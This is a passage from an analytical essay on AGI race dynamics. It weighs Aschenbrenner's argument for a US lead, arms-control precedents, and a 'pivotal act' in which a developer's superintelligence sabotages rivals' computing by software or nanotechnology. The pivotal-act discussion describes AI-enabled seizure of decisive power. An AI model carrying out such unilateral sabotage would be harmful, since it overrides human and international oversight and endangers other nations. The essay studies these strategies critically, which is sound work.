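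Sabotage by software would be quicker but less complete. The same reader pointed out that the attack would have to reach networks that aren't connected to the internet, work on many operating systems and deal with backups kept elsewhere. It couldn't break spare GPUs sitting in a warehouse. Another reader thought that nanotechnology could copy itself from simple ingredients, as living cells do, and so would need no factories. The engineer replied that somebody would still have to build the first machine. A superintelligence might well find a faster way that none of them had thought of. But a developer can't plan on this, and would have to trust the AI even more if it couldn't understand the method.

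### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

A government might do better than a company, because it can protect a lead and doesn't risk being stopped by its own police. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that the private sector may be unable to make very powerful AI safe and secure. Aschenbrenner gives the fullest argument for a national lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to make older armed forces useless within years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands of Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

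Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead for safety as well as for power. During the rapid growth of AI abilities that he expects, developers might need to stop for six months to check that they were still in control. The United States could do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly continue. Tan's model of safety research gives an idea of how much the length of the lead could matter. If four years of research make an AGI 80 per cent likely to be safe, two years make it 55 per cent likely. A developer that reached AGI after two years could raise that to 58 per cent by using a two-month lead for more research, or to 80 per cent by using a two-year lead.

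This is a serious argument, and it doesn't require the leader to attack anybody. But the leader has to be willing to use its lead for safety research, and the gaps that Epoch measured are closer to two months than two years. Seven months of extra research would raise the chance of a safe AGI from 55 to about 65 per cent, but by then China would have caught up. To get a two-year lead, the United States would have to go faster, slow China down or both, and either would give China more reason to hurry.

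Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", at least in the early phase of superintelligence. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a cheater could gain little by building a few more. A cheater would gain far more if a few months' lead in AGI brought dominance. He also thinks that by the time both governments take the danger seriously enough to sign, both will understand how much they could win by cheating. This is a strong objection to an agreement signed at the last minute, but a weaker one to an agreement that stops training far below AGI, because a cheater would then need years of secret work to gain a decisive advantage.

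Aschenbrenner's own plan also ends in an agreement. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepts rules on safety and proliferation. He hopes this would prevent a desperate attack. But if American superintelligence could really disarm China, nothing would make the United States keep the agreement afterwards. If Fearon is right that China could still retaliate, China could enforce the agreement, but the United States wouldn't have the dominance the plan relies on. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that, at least initially, each side would have a tremendous incentive to strike first and disable the other's computers to avoid falling permanently behind.

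*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply published on a forum, objects that his account helps create the race it claims to describe. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove threats to human survival in the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence rather than dangers to humanity as a whole. It is plausible that a document could fuel a race, since a published Chinese strategy was enough to alarm OpenAI's founders in 2017. But Washington has not closely followed the course Aschenbrenner predicted. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger checked his forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, noting that commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security response he expected. These policies sell off the American lead, so Washington does not appear to be preparing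 to use it for safety.

### Bargaining from ahead

A leader could try to trade its advantage earlier, while its rival can still enforce a deal. NATO did something similar in 1979, when it decided to put new American nuclear missiles in western Europe from 1983 while offering to negotiate limits on them and on the Soviet SS-20s already pointed at the region. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived. In 1987 the two superpowers signed a treaty that abolished all their land-based missiles of that range, and inspectors watched both sides destroy them.

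The preparations probably helped NATO get the treaty, but they also made 1983 one of the tensest years of the Cold War. An American government could similarly offer to stop at a certain level of AI if China did, and say it would continue if China didn't. The offer would be more believable now, when the United States would give up a lead of several months, than on the eve of superintelligence. But the agreement would be harder to carry out than the missile treaty, because nobody can destroy what researchers have learned.

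Some of Critch's readers preferred a conditional rule. One suggested that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning developer that finds itself able to carry one out should do so. By then, the reader argued, other developers must be close to having an AI that could do the same, and regulation has evidently failed because it didn't stop the first developer. This rule avoids recruiting people for an attack, but rivals couldn't distinguish a company following it from one with a secret plan, and the unilateralist's curse would still affect who decides that the time to act has come.

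A more deliberate version is to work for an agreement and keep the pivotal act in reserve. Suppose an agreement has a 10 per cent chance of holding and, as in the original example, cooperation alone gives a 35 per cent chance of survival. If the developer could act alone whenever the agreement failed, with the same 32 per cent chance of survival as before, the total would rise to almost 37 per cent. This assumes that the reserve plan doesn't discourage anyone from signing. If the plan reduces the agreement's chance of holding to less than about 6 per cent, survival is more likely without the plan. When an agreement starts with a 30 per cent chance of holding, a fall to 27 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit.

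The reserve is therefore most useful when cooperation is almost hopeless, and it easily does harm when cooperation has a real chance. It also has to be ready when the agreement fails, so the developer must keep building AGI during the negotiations, which a halt would forbid.
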